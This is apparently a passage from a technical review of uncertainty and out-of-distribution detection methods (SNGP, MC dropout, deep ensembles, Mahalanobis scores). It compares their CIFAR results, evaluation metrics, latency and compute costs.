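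Precision depends on the ratio of OOD to familiar inputs in the test set. Suppose a threshold catches 90% of OOD inputs and raises false alarms on 10% of familiar ones. With 1,000 inputs of each kind, there are 900 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so precision is 0.90. With 100 OOD inputs and 10,000 familiar ones, there are 90 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones, so precision falls to about 0.08. The point on the ROC curve is the same in both cases, because the true positive rate is calculated only over OOD inputs and the false positive rate only over familiar ones.

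The whole area shifts in the same way. The table below repeats the six-input example, then replaces each familiar input with ten that have the same score. In the last row, the familiar inputs are the positive class, the class the detector is supposed to find, and low uncertainty counts as a detection.

| OOD inputs | Familiar inputs | Positive class | AUROC | AUPR | AUPR by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
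| 3 | 3 | OOD | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | OOD | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 30 | Familiar | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The detector is equally good in every row, even though its AUPR is 0.99 in one and 0.74 in another. A random score would reach 0.91 in the first case and 0.09 in the second. An AUPR is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which class is positive and how many inputs of each kind the test contains.

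In research benchmarks, the proportion of positives often depends only on the sizes of the datasets. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, and that of SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, has 26,032. If CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution set and SVHN is the OOD set and the positive class, a random score has an AUPR of 0.72. If CIFAR-100, which also has 10,000 test images, replaces SVHN, a random score has an AUPR of 0.50. A method's higher AUPR on SVHN than on CIFAR-100 may therefore be partly due to the larger number of positives. AUPR is suitable for comparing methods on the same test set with the same positive class, but not for judging which of two OOD datasets is harder, unless the proportion of positives is the same for both.

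For a deployed system, the positive class should be what the detector is meant to find, and the test set should have roughly the same proportion of OOD inputs as the system will encounter. If OOD inputs are rare, AUROC can make a detector look better than it will be in use. The threshold above catches 90% of OOD inputs with a 10% false alarm rate, which looks good on an ROC curve. But with 100 OOD inputs and 10,000 familiar ones, more than nine in ten alarms are false.

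### Catching the network's own errors

Researchers also use AUROC to measure how well an uncertainty score finds a network's mistakes. The positive class is then wrong predictions on familiar inputs, and AUROC is the probability that a random wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a random right one. This task differs from OOD detection. A blurred photograph from a known class should have high uncertainty when the aim is to catch likely errors, but flagging it as OOD would be a false alarm. Paplhám and colleagues found that the methods rank differently on such tasks.

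Better calibration does not necessarily help to find errors. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with one of a few fixed values, lowered the AUROC for error detection because many predictions ended up tied. A score can also rank answers well when its scale is badly distorted. The confidence that language models report about their own answers is often on the wrong scale, so *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC instead of ECE.

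Ashukha and colleagues warn against comparing these AUROC values between models, because each model makes different errors and so its AUROC is calculated with different labels. Suppose network A gets 10 of 100 inputs wrong. Five of the errors have a higher uncertainty than any correct prediction, and the other five are scattered evenly among the correct ones, so its AUROC is (5 × 1 + 5 × 0.5)/10 = 0.75. Network B gets the first five inputs right, with ordinary confidence, and makes the same other five errors. Its AUROC is 0.5, although it is more accurate. The objection does not apply to ordinary OOD detection, where every model is tested on the same inputs with the same labels.

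They suggest a curve that shows accuracy on the remaining inputs after the system rejects a given share of the most uncertain ones. With no rejections, network A is right on 90% of inputs and network B on 95%. After each rejects five of 100 inputs, network A has 5 errors among the remaining 95, an accuracy of 94.7%, and network B's expected accuracy is about 95%. The area under such a curve increases with both accuracy and the quality of the ranking. Paplhám and colleagues use a similar curve, of average loss against the share of inputs accepted, and rescale its area so that 0 stands for the best possible order and 1 for a random one. Their version measures only the quality of the ranking, so it doesn't show which network makes fewer mistakes.

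### Latency

Latency is the time a method takes to process one input on stated hardware. The same network may take a few milliseconds on a data-centre processor and far longer on a phone, so a useful comparison runs every method on the same device and includes a deterministic network as a reference.

Batch size, the number of inputs the hardware processes together, matters as much. Suppose a processor takes 10 milliseconds for one image and 200 for a batch of 100. The batch averages 2 milliseconds per image, but this figure describes throughput, the rate at which the system processes inputs. A user with one image in the batch waits at least 200 milliseconds. For a chatbot that has to answer at once, the latency for a batch of one is usually the relevant figure.

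For MC dropout and deep ensembles, the report should also state whether the passes ran one after another or in parallel. Ten passes of 10 milliseconds each take 100 milliseconds in sequence. Ten devices running in parallel could finish in little more than 10 milliseconds, with the same total computation but ten times the hardware. A single device with spare capacity may take a time between the two. An ensemble may also have to load its M sets of weights in turn, whereas MC dropout reuses one set. For SNGP, the measured time should include the variance calculation and any sampling of logits at the output layer, since a deterministic network needs neither.

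## CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: two sets of results from one research group

The group that developed SNGP compared all four methods on the same image data twice, in the 2020 paper that introduced SNGP and in the extended version of 2022. In both, SNGP is good at detecting images that look nothing like the training data. The results differ on how well it detects unfamiliar images that resemble the training data, on calibration for CIFAR-100, and on how much spectral normalization contributes.

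### The experiment

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 50,000 small color photographs for training and 10,000 for testing, divided into 10 and 100 classes respectively. Every method used a Wide ResNet-28-10, a residual network with 28 layers that are ten times as wide as in the standard design. MC dropout averaged the predictions from ten passes through the network, and the deep ensemble averaged the predictions of ten networks. Liu and colleagues repeated each experiment with ten random seeds and reported the averages.

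The group measured accuracy, NLL and ECE (with 15 bins) on the clean test images and on copies corrupted in 15 ways, such as noise, blur and pixelation, at five strengths. They tested OOD detection with images from SVHN and from whichever CIFAR set the network wasn't trained on. SVHN is far-OOD because its house numbers hardly resemble the CIFAR photographs. The other CIFAR set is near-OOD because it has different classes but similar subjects and the same style of picture.

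### The 2020 results

| Training set | Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE | ECE, corrupted | NLL | AUPR, SVHN | AUPR, other CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Deterministic | 96.0 | 0.023 | 0.153 | 0.158 | 0.781 | 0.835 |
| CIFAR-10 | MC dropout | 96.0 | 0.021 | 0.116 | 0.173 | 0.971 | 0.832 |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble | 96.6 | 0.010 | 0.087 | 0.114 | 0.964 | 0.888 |
| CIFAR-10 | SNGP | 95.9 | 0.018 | 0.090 | 0.138 | 0.990 | 0.905 |
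| CIFAR-100 | Deterministic | 79.8 | 0.085 | 0.239 | 0.872 | 0.882 | 0.745 |
| CIFAR-100 | MC dropout | 79.6 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.825 | 0.832 | 0.757 |
| CIFAR-100 | Deep ensemble | 80.2 | 0.021 | 0.138 | 0.666 | 0.888 | 0.780 |
| CIFAR-100 | SNGP | 79.9 | 0.025 | 0.117 | 0.847 | 0.923 | 0.801 |

SNGP had the best AUPR in all four OOD tests and took about a sixth of the deep ensemble's running time. The ensemble had the best accuracy and NLL. SNGP and the ensemble were about equally well calibrated on clean CIFAR-100 images, since SNGP's ECE was 0.025 with a spread of 0.012 across seeds. MC dropout did badly on corrupted images. Its accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 was 42.6%, compared with 50.5% for the deterministic network.

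The AUPR values are higher for SVHN than for the other CIFAR set partly because SVHN has the larger test set. Liu and colleagues do not name the positive class, but they use the uncertainty score to predict that an image is OOD, which implies that OOD images are the positives. If they used the full test sets, the chance level is 0.72 on SVHN and 0.50 on the other CIFAR set. The results fit this reading. The deterministic network trained on CIFAR-100 has an AUPR of 0.882 on SVHN and 0.745 on CIFAR-10, yet its 2022 AUROC was nearly the same on both, at 0.799 and 0.795. If in-distribution images had been the positives, the AUPR should have been lower on SVHN than on CIFAR-10.

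The table's AUPR of 0.781 on SVHN for the deterministic network trained on CIFAR-10 is suspicious. It is barely above chance, although MC dropout reached 0.971 with the same architecture. In 2022 a deterministic network had an AUROC of 0.954 on this pair of datasets with the same uncertainty score. With SVHN as the positive class and the full test sets, that implies an AUPR of at least 0.92. The 2020 networks may have been much worse at this task, or the entry may be a mistake. Either way, the gap between 0.781 and 0.990 is poor evidence of what SNGP adds to a deterministic network.

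### The 2022 results

| Training set | Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE | ECE, corrupted | NLL | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, other CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Deterministic | 95.8 | 0.028 | 0.153 | 0.183 | 0.946 | 0.893 |
| CIFAR-10 | MC dropout | 95.7 | 0.013 | 0.099 | 0.145 | 0.934 | 0.903 |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble | 96.4 | 0.011 | 0.092 | 0.124 | 0.947 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-10 | SNGP | 95.7 | 0.017 | 0.099 | 0.149 | 0.960 | 0.902 |
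| CIFAR-100 | Deterministic | 80.4 | 0.107 | 0.258 | 0.941 | 0.799 | 0.795 |
| CIFAR-100 | MC dropout | 80.2 | 0.031 | 0.136 | 0.762 | 0.800 | 0.797 |
| CIFAR-100 | Deep ensemble | 82.5 | 0.041 | 0.146 | 0.674 | 0.812 | 0.814 |
| CIFAR-100 | SNGP | 80.3 | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.761 | 0.846 | 0.798 |

SNGP still leads on SVHN, but the deep ensemble now leads in both near-OOD tests. For networks trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against CIFAR-10, SNGP scored 0.801 to the ensemble's 0.780 in 2020. Here it scores 0.798 to the ensemble's 0.814, only 0.003 ahead of the deterministic network.

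Other changes favor SNGP. Its ECE on clean CIFAR-100 images is now lower than the ensemble's, at 0.030 against 0.041, and on corrupted CIFAR-100 images it is less than half the ensemble's. In 2020 the ensemble had the lower NLL on corrupted images, at 0.815 against 0.935 on CIFAR-10 and 2.281 against 2.626 on CIFAR-100. In 2022 SNGP had the lower NLL on both, at 0.745 against 0.768 and 1.919 against 2.078, despite its lower accuracy.

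The 2022 comparison also includes IsoMax+, a single network trained with a loss based on distances to a prototype for each class. On CIFAR-10 its near-OOD AUROC was 0.918, higher than the ten-network ensemble's, but its probabilities were badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.525. Liu and colleagues attribute the high ECE to underconfidence.

### What changed between the papers

The papers and their appendices describe these settings:

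| Setting | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| OOD measure | AUPR | AUROC |
| Uncertainty score | Dempster–Shafer score | Low confidence (maximum softmax probability) |
| Normalization of OOD images | Not described | With the training set's statistics |
| SNGP's probabilities | Average over ten sampled sets of logits | Mean-field formula |
| SNGP's kernel amplitude σ | In effect 1 | Fitted: 20 on CIFAR-10, 7.5 on CIFAR-100 |
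| SNGP's covariance | Running average, one matrix per class | Plain sum, one shared matrix on CIFAR-100 |
| Bound on the spectral norm | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Learning rate | 0.04 on CIFAR-10, 0.08 on CIFAR-100 | The same |
| Training epochs | 250 for SNGP | The same |

None of these differences explains why the ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 80.2% to 82.5%, because accuracy does not depend on the OOD score and the ensemble does not use SNGP's settings. The deterministic network improved much less, from 79.8% to 80.4%. Averaging ten networks added 0.4 percentage points in 2020 and 2.1 in 2022, so the 2020 ensemble was probably weaker than it should have been. MC dropout's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images rose even more, from 42.6% to 54.6%.

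The most likely explanation is that the researchers retrained the baselines with better code or settings. Both papers used the group's shared library of baseline methods, which was still under development in those years, but neither paper gives this as a reason. Both appendices also list 250 epochs for SNGP and 200 for the original Wide ResNet recipe, but don't make clear which applied to the baselines. If the baselines were trained for 200, SNGP was trained for 25% more epochs.

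The ensemble's ECE on clean CIFAR-100 images nearly doubled, from 0.021 to 0.041, while its NLL hardly changed, from 0.666 to 0.674. Its predictions were about as good overall, but their confidence matched their accuracy less closely. Averaging may have lowered the confidence too far, but the tables do not show whether the ensemble was overconfident or underconfident.

SNGP's calibration benefited from the σ fitted in 2022, which acts much like a temperature. None of the baselines in the tables had a fitted temperature, so the drop in ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.107 for the deterministic network to 0.030 for SNGP does not by itself show any benefit from distance awareness.

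Image classifiers usually normalize their inputs by subtracting the training set's average color and dividing by its spread. If OOD images are normalized differently, they may reach the network with unusual brightness or contrast, which could make them easier or harder to detect. The 2022 version applies the training set's statistics to every image, but it is unknown whether the 2020 experiments did the same.

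### The effect of the uncertainty score

The Dempster–Shafer score, which all methods used in 2020, depends on the size of the logits:

u(x) = K / (K + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

where K is the number of classes and z₁ to z_K are the logits. Suppose a two-class network gives one input logits of 4 and 0 and another input logits of 0 and −4. Its confidence is 0.982 for both, because the softmax depends only on the difference. The Dempster–Shafer uncertainty is 2/57.6 = 0.03 for the first input and 2/3.02 = 0.66 for the second.

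This score suits SNGP because SNGP's logits should shrink toward zero far from the training data. It is less suitable for an ordinary network, because adding the same number to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the classification loss, so training leaves the overall level of the logits partly arbitrary. Liu and colleagues chose the score because it worked better for distance-aware models, and applied it to every method.

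The appendix also does not describe how the researchers applied this score to the ensemble, whose averaged probabilities have no logits of their own. Using the logarithms of those probabilities would not work. Their exponentials sum to 1, so every image would get the same score, K/(K + 1). They must have combined the ten networks' logits or scores in some other way.

The 2022 appendix reports AUROC with both scores for the deterministic network and SNGP, which shows how much the choice matters:

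| Training set and OOD set | Deterministic, confidence | Deterministic, Dempster–Shafer | SNGP, confidence | SNGP, Dempster–Shafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.946 | 0.954 | 0.960 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.799 | 0.841 | 0.846 | 0.894 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.905 | 0.903 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.795 | 0.804 | 0.798 | 0.784 |

(For SNGP trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, the appendix has 0.905 where the main results have 0.902.)

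On SVHN, the Dempster–Shafer score improves detection for both the deterministic network and SNGP, and SNGP still does better. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, switching to this score raises the deterministic network's AUROC by 0.042, about as much as the 0.047 gained by replacing the network with SNGP and keeping the confidence score.

The near-OOD results are more surprising. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, going back to the 2020 score lowers SNGP's AUROC to 0.784, below the deterministic network's 0.804. The change of score therefore cannot explain why SNGP lost its lead over the ensemble. The remaining candidates are the change from AUPR to AUROC, the retrained networks and possibly the normalization. AUPR gives more weight to the images ranked most uncertain, so the two measures can order methods differently even when both classes have the same number of images. Separating these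 causes would require evaluating the original 2020 scores with AUROC.

### Which part of SNGP does the work

Both papers include ablations that use only one of SNGP's two components. The results for CIFAR-100 show the largest disagreement:

| Network | ECE, 2020 | ECE, 2022 | AUPR, CIFAR-10 as OOD, 2020 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 as OOD, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0.085 | 0.107 | 0.745 | 0.795 |
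| Spectral normalization only | 0.098 | 0.111 | 0.745 | 0.793 |
| Gaussian-process layer only | 0.064 | 0.034 | 0.746 | 0.797 |
| SNGP (both) | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.801 | 0.798 |

In the 2020 results, SNGP seemed to need both spectral normalization and the Gaussian-process layer, as the theory of distance awareness predicts. Neither component improved near-OOD detection on CIFAR-100 by itself, but together they raised AUPR by more than 0.05. On CIFAR-10, the Gaussian-process layer alone gave worse probabilities than the deterministic network, with an NLL of 0.221 against 0.158, while full SNGP reached 0.138.

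The 2022 results do not show the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, the network with only the Gaussian-process layer had the same ECE (0.017), NLL (0.149) and near-OOD AUROC (0.902) as full SNGP, and a slightly higher AUROC on SVHN (0.964 against 0.960). On CIFAR-100, full SNGP had the higher AUROC on SVHN (0.846 against 0.835), but each figure varied by about 0.02 across seeds. Spectral normalization without the Gaussian-process layer made almost no difference on either dataset.

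The fitted σ could explain part of this. If the network with only the Gaussian-process layer also had a fitted σ in 2022, its calibration should have improved much as it would with temperature scaling. But Liu and colleagues found that σ generally had little effect on OOD detection, because it rescales the uncertainty without changing how the inputs rank. It therefore should not explain why spectral normalization no longer helped near-OOD detection.

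Both papers set the spectral norm bound to 6.0, which is too loose for the distance-preservation theorem to apply. The 2022 results are consistent with such a loose bound having little effect on the features. Spectral normalization might still help with a tighter bound or another type of data, but for CIFAR images and this architecture, the more recent evidence indicates that nearly all of SNGP's advantage comes from its output layer.

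### SNGP ensembles and AugMix

In 2022 Liu and colleagues also trained ensembles of ten SNGP networks. These were as accurate as ordinary deep ensembles on clean images, at 96.4% on CIFAR-10 and 82.5% on CIFAR-100. They were much better calibrated on corrupted images, with an ECE of 0.042 compared with 0.092 on CIFAR-10, and 0.064 compared with 0.146 on CIFAR-100. With SVHN as the out-of-distribution data, AUROC increased from 0.947 to 0.967 for the CIFAR-10 models and from 0.812 to 0.838 for the CIFAR-100 models. The near-OOD gains in AUROC were small, at 0.006 and 0.005 respectively.

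These gains come with the same qualifications as those of a single SNGP network. The researchers refitted σ for the ensembles, setting it to 30 on CIFAR-10 and 5.0 on CIFAR-100, but made no comparable adjustment to the ordinary ensembles. Spectral normalization again made little difference. An ensemble of networks with only the Gaussian-process layer had an ECE of 0.041 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 0.065 on corrupted CIFAR-100 images.

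Combining SNGP with MC dropout was less successful. On CIFAR-10 the clean ECE fell from 0.017 to 0.009, but on CIFAR-100 it rose from 0.030 to 0.128 on clean images and from 0.060 to 0.116 on corrupted ones. Liu and colleagues write that combining SNGP networks through either MC dropout or ensembling improves every metric over a single model, but the CIFAR-100 results contradict this. ECE probably rose there because averaging over dropout masks lowered the confidence of a network that was already well calibrated.

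AugMix takes a different approach. It is a data augmentation method that trains the network on mixtures of altered versions of each image. The altered images show the network which changes do not affect the class. Applied to CIFAR-10 in 2022, it had a larger effect on several measures than SNGP did:

| Network, trained on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, corrupted (%) | ECE | ECE, corrupted | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
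|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 79.0 | 0.028 | 0.153 | 0.946 | 0.893 |
| SNGP | 79.3 | 0.017 | 0.099 | 0.960 | 0.902 |
| SNGP ensemble | 81.1 | 0.009 | 0.042 | 0.967 | 0.920 |
| Deterministic with AugMix | 87.5 | 0.014 | 0.035 | 0.958 | 0.923 |
| SNGP with AugMix | 87.1 | 0.009 | 0.026 | 0.976 | 0.925 |

One deterministic network trained with AugMix was more accurate and better calibrated on corrupted images than ten SNGP networks trained without it, and about as good at near-OOD detection. The corrupted-image test favors AugMix, because training on altered images prepares a network for altered test images. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the corrupted images are close to the augmented training data. This explains the improvement in near-OOD detection less well, because the CIFAR-100 images used in that test were not corrupted.

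AugMix helped less on CIFAR-100. It raised the deterministic network's accuracy on corrupted images from 55.0% to 66.4%, but the network's ECE on clean images was still 0.082, and its near-OOD AUROC rose only from 0.795 to 0.798. Adding AugMix to SNGP worsened its ECE on clean images from 0.030 to 0.042 but raised its AUROC on SVHN from 0.846 to 0.870.

Liu and colleagues interpret AugMix as another way to make features distance aware, so they expected it to help a network with only the Gaussian-process layer. On CIFAR-10, it raised that network's near-OOD AUROC from 0.902 to 0.927. But it raised the deterministic network's AUROC slightly more, from 0.893 to 0.923, even though that network has no distance-aware output layer. Better features in general would explain both gains equally well.

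### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

The comparisons so far use only a deterministic network's logits or probabilities. However, Mukhoti and colleagues (2021) argue in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that softmax probabilities are suitable for finding ambiguous inputs but not unfamiliar ones, and that the network's features can identify unfamiliar inputs without a Gaussian-process layer. Their method trains an ordinary softmax network with spectral normalization. After training, it fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and treats an input as unfamiliar if its features have low density under these distributions. The classifier's predictions stay the same, and each input still needs only one forward pass.

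If this works, some of SNGP's advantage over the deterministic network comes from an unsuitable uncertainty score and would disappear with a better one. The 2022 SNGP appendix contains a similar test. It fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, but with one covariance matrix shared by all classes, whereas Mukhoti and colleagues give each class its own. The score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, which measures distance relative to how much the features vary in each direction:

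distance(x) = the smallest value over classes k of (h(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μₖ)

Here μₖ is the average feature vector of class k, and Σ is the feature covariance matrix shared by all classes. A variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data. This removes the influence of features that vary similarly across all classes.

The next table compares the two networks, each using whichever of the four scores gave it the highest AUROC. Choosing the score from the test results biases the AUROCs upward, but the procedure is the same for both networks. The ensemble's figures are from the main results and use confidence only.

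| Training set and OOD set | Deterministic, best score | SNGP, best score | Deep ensemble, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.959 (Mahalanobis) | 0.982 (Dempster–Shafer) | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.841 (Dempster–Shafer) | 0.894 (Dempster–Shafer) | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10, textures | 0.994 (Mahalanobis) | 0.988 (Dempster–Shafer) | not reported |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.894 (Dempster–Shafer) | 0.905 (confidence) | 0.914 |
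| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.809 (relative Mahalanobis) | 0.804 (relative Mahalanobis) | 0.814 |

The objection is partly right. On textures, a set of close-up photographs of surfaces, the deterministic network's AUROC rises from 0.902 with confidence to 0.994 with the Mahalanobis distance, higher than any SNGP result. When the training set is CIFAR-10 and the OOD data is SVHN, the deterministic network with the Mahalanobis distance matches the 0.960 that SNGP gets with confidence, but SNGP does better with the Dempster–Shafer score. In the hardest near-OOD test, where the networks are trained on CIFAR-100 and the OOD data is CIFAR-10, the deterministic network is slightly ahead of SNGP. The deep ensemble does best in both near-OOD tests, even though it uses only the confidence score.

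The results go against the objection when CIFAR-100 is the training set and SVHN is the OOD set. The Mahalanobis distance gives the deterministic network an AUROC of 0.764, lower than the AUROC from its own confidence. A spectrally normalized softmax network, the kind Mukhoti and colleagues use, reaches only 0.752. These results show that a Gaussian fitted to the features is not always a good measure of unfamiliarity. They aren't a complete test of Mukhoti and colleagues' method, because a separate covariance for each class may describe the features better.

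The Mahalanobis distance detects OOD inputs especially poorly when computed on SNGP's own features, even though SNGP is designed to preserve distances. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and SVHN as the OOD set, its AUROC is 0.533, close to chance, while SNGP's Dempster–Shafer score reaches 0.894. Liu and colleagues suggest that networks with a Gaussian-process layer keep background features that make the raw distance less reliable. The relative Mahalanobis distance raises the AUROC to 0.712, which fits this explanation but is still well below the Dempster–Shafer result.

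Liu and colleagues respond to Mukhoti and colleagues, and to others who put different probabilistic models on spectrally regularized networks. They accept that these methods give encouraging results on small benchmarks such as CIFAR, but say that the methods need too much computation for tasks with many classes, such as ImageNet, and that SNGP is easy to use on such tasks.

Fitting a separate Gaussian to each class requires storing a covariance matrix per class. The ResNet-50 commonly used on ImageNet produces 2,048 features, so each matrix has 4.2 million entries, and the matrices for all 1,000 classes need about 17 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. ImageNet also has only about 1,300 training images per class, fewer than the number of features, so each estimated matrix has no inverse unless the engineer adds something to its diagonal or simplifies it. CIFAR-100 has the same problem, with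 500 training images per class and 640 features in a Wide ResNet-28-10.

A shared covariance matrix mostly avoids both problems, since ImageNet would then need only one matrix, estimated from more than a million images. The 2022 version of SNGP makes a similar simplification, using one shared matrix for tasks with many classes. The reply therefore justifies simplifying the Gaussians on large tasks, but not SNGP's comparison with the deterministic network on CIFAR, where fitting them was feasible.

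## Inference time, and how many ensemble members each method is worth

The CIFAR comparisons compare one network with ten, so they partly measure the effect of ten times the computation. Anyone choosing between the methods needs to know how much computation each takes to train and run, how much storage it needs, and whether the same resources would help more if used another way.

### Running times in the 2020 paper

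In 2020, Liu and colleagues timed every method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CLINC, a set of chatbot requests in 150 categories. They classified the CLINC requests with the language model BERT. MC dropout used ten passes, and the ensemble had ten networks. The table gives milliseconds per example, with the ratio to the deterministic network's time in brackets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CLINC |
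|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 3.91 (1.0) | 5.20 (1.0) | 10.42 (1.0) |
| MC dropout | 27.10 (6.9) | 46.79 (9.0) | 85.62 (8.2) |
| Deep ensemble | 38.10 (9.7) | 42.06 (8.1) | 84.46 (8.1) |
| SNGP | 6.25 (1.6) | 6.94 (1.3) | 17.36 (1.7) |

The large gap in inference time is believable, because ten forward passes took roughly seven to ten times as long as one, while SNGP took less than twice as long as the deterministic network.

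Smaller timing differences are not reliable. The deterministic network took 33% longer on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although the only change was from 10 outputs to 100. The extra outputs add 57,600 multiplications per image to a total of about five billion. This unexplained 33% is as large as SNGP's overhead on CIFAR-100. MC dropout and the ensemble both make ten passes through the same architecture, yet MC dropout took 29% less time than the ensemble on CIFAR-10 and 11% more on CIFAR-100.

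The ablations give further reason to doubt these timings. A network with spectral normalization but an ordinary output layer took 33% longer than the deterministic network on CIFAR-10 and 67% longer on CLINC. Spectral normalization rescales the weights during training, so the finished network should need no extra computation, and on CLINC the researchers applied it to only one layer. Their code may have kept recomputing the normalization at test time, or the runs may have differed in some other way. On CLINC, this network and full SNGP both took exactly 17.36 ms, even though full SNGP also has to compute a Gaussian-process layer.

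With one covariance matrix per class, as in the 2020 algorithm, computing SNGP's variance adds about 0.2% to the network's operations on CIFAR-10 and 2% on CIFAR-100. CLINC has more classes and the BERT version used 2,048 features, so the variance takes about 630 million multiplications, nearly a quarter of what BERT needs for a 32-token sentence. A single shared matrix would reduce this to 4 million. Efficient code should therefore run SNGP on CIFAR images almost as fast as a deterministic network, and the measured overheads of 33% and 60% are probably due more to the implementation than to the method.

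### What parallel hardware changes

Liu and colleagues trained their networks on an eight-core TPU v2, a Google processor for machine learning, with 32 examples per core. They do not say whether they used the same device for the timings, how large the batches were, or whether the ten passes ran one after another. The times may therefore be batch averages rather than the time taken to process a single input. The ratios are more useful than the absolute times for this reason, though they could also change on other hardware.

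If its ten members ran in parallel on separate devices, the ensemble could return a prediction in 4 or 5 ms on the CIFAR data. That is less than the time measured for SNGP, but the ensemble's total computation would not fall. Running in parallel helps an operator who needs quick predictions and has idle devices, but not one whose devices are all busy, because ten devices each running one SNGP network could process ten inputs in roughly the time the ensemble takes to process one.

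In MC dropout, the layers before the first dropout layer give the same output in every pass, so the software can compute them once and rerun only the rest. In the VGG16 networks that Ashukha and colleagues tested, dropout was applied only to the inputs of the first two fully connected layers, near the end of the network, so extra passes could add almost no computation. Their Wide ResNet-28-10 had dropout inside its residual blocks, so nearly the whole network had to run again for each pass.

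### Training and memory

A Wide ResNet-28-10 has about 36.5 million weights, which take up 146 megabytes at four bytes each. The costs below are for this network.

| Method | Training | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | One run | 146 MB |
| MC dropout | One run, sometimes longer | 146 MB |
| Deep ensemble of ten | Ten runs | 1.46 GB |
| SNGP | One run, with small additions | 146 MB, plus 4 MB per covariance matrix |

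MC dropout's single training run can take longer because dropout slows learning. Ashukha and colleagues trained their Wide ResNets for 400 epochs with dropout and 300 without. They found that dropout made no significant difference to the final accuracy of the ordinary network, so the extra 100 epochs help only if the passes at test time turn out to be useful.

Training a deep ensemble is often a larger obstacle than running it. Ashukha and colleagues took about 5.5 days to train one ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a single V100 GPU, so a ten-member ensemble would take about 55 GPU-days. Training the members in parallel on ten GPUs would take less than a week but use the same total GPU time.

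SNGP adds little training overhead, but its memory use depends heavily on how many covariance matrices it keeps. Keeping one per class takes about 420 MB on CIFAR-100, nearly three times the size of the network, and 2.5 GB on CLINC, compared with about 440 MB for BERT. The 2022 version avoids this problem by sharing one matrix across classes.

### The deep-ensemble-equivalent score

Ashukha and colleagues rated each method by the number of networks a deep ensemble needs to match it. To measure deep ensembles of many sizes, they trained 128 copies of each of four architectures on each CIFAR dataset, 1,024 networks in all, and 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They then compared the ensembles with MC dropout and several other ways of averaging predictions, using NLL on ordinary test images after fitting a temperature to each method.

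The deep-ensemble-equivalent score of a method with k passes is

DEE(k) = the smallest l ≥ 1 for which an ensemble of l networks has an NLL at least as low as the method's

The ensemble size l need not be a whole number, because the researchers interpolated linearly between the results for neighboring sizes. A method that needs ten forward passes and scores 2 does no better than two independent networks, which would run five times faster.

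They applied MC dropout to VGG16, with a dropout rate of 0.5, and to the Wide ResNet, with a rate of 0.3. These are some of the NLLs after temperature scaling:

| Network and data | One network | MC dropout, 10 passes | MC dropout, 100 passes | Ensemble of 5 | Ensemble of 10 | Ensemble of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.223 | 0.224 | 0.223 | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.134 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.124 | 0.119 | 0.117 | 0.097 | 0.095 | 0.090 |
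| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 1.087 | 1.098 | 1.084 | 0.840 | 0.794 | 0.723 |

The scores appear only as curves, but the NLLs give upper bounds for them. For the Wide ResNet, increasing the ensemble from one network to five lowered the NLL from 0.123 to 0.097. If the four added networks had contributed equally, ten dropout passes would match 1.6 networks and a hundred would match 1.9. The first few added networks normally help most, so the true scores should be lower. For VGG16, a hundred passes match at most 1.2 networks on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on CIFAR-100. Ten passes on CIFAR-100 did worse than one ordinary network, so they get the minimum score of 1.

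In the VGG16 comparison, the single network was also trained with dropout, so the two methods differ only in whether dropout stays on at test time. On CIFAR-10, a hundred passes with dropout on gave the same NLL as one pass with it off.

Running more dropout passes does not close the gap with the ensemble. On the Wide ResNet, a single dropout pass had an NLL of 0.130, worse than the deterministic network's 0.124, because a random mask removes useful units. Five passes brought it to 0.120, and the next 95 lowered it by only 0.003. The ensemble's gains also level off, with five networks giving about four-fifths of the improvement from a hundred, but at a much lower NLL. This is consistent with the argument that dropout masks sample around one solution while separately trained networks reach different ones.

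The score depends on how well the reference ensemble was trained. On CIFAR-10 with the Wide ResNet, about 70 snapshots (copies of the weights saved at intervals during one long training run) scored as high as 100 independent networks, and Ashukha and colleagues suspect that the independent networks had not trained for long enough. The score is also measured only on images similar to the training data, and the scaled log-likelihood it is based on is closely correlated with accuracy, so a method with a score near 1 could still be good at detecting OOD inputs.

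SNGP appeared after this study and has no such score. Its NLL in the 2020 CIFAR-10 results lies between those of a single network and an ensemble of ten, but Liu and colleagues did not apply temperature scaling to any of the three.

### Other ways to spend the same computation

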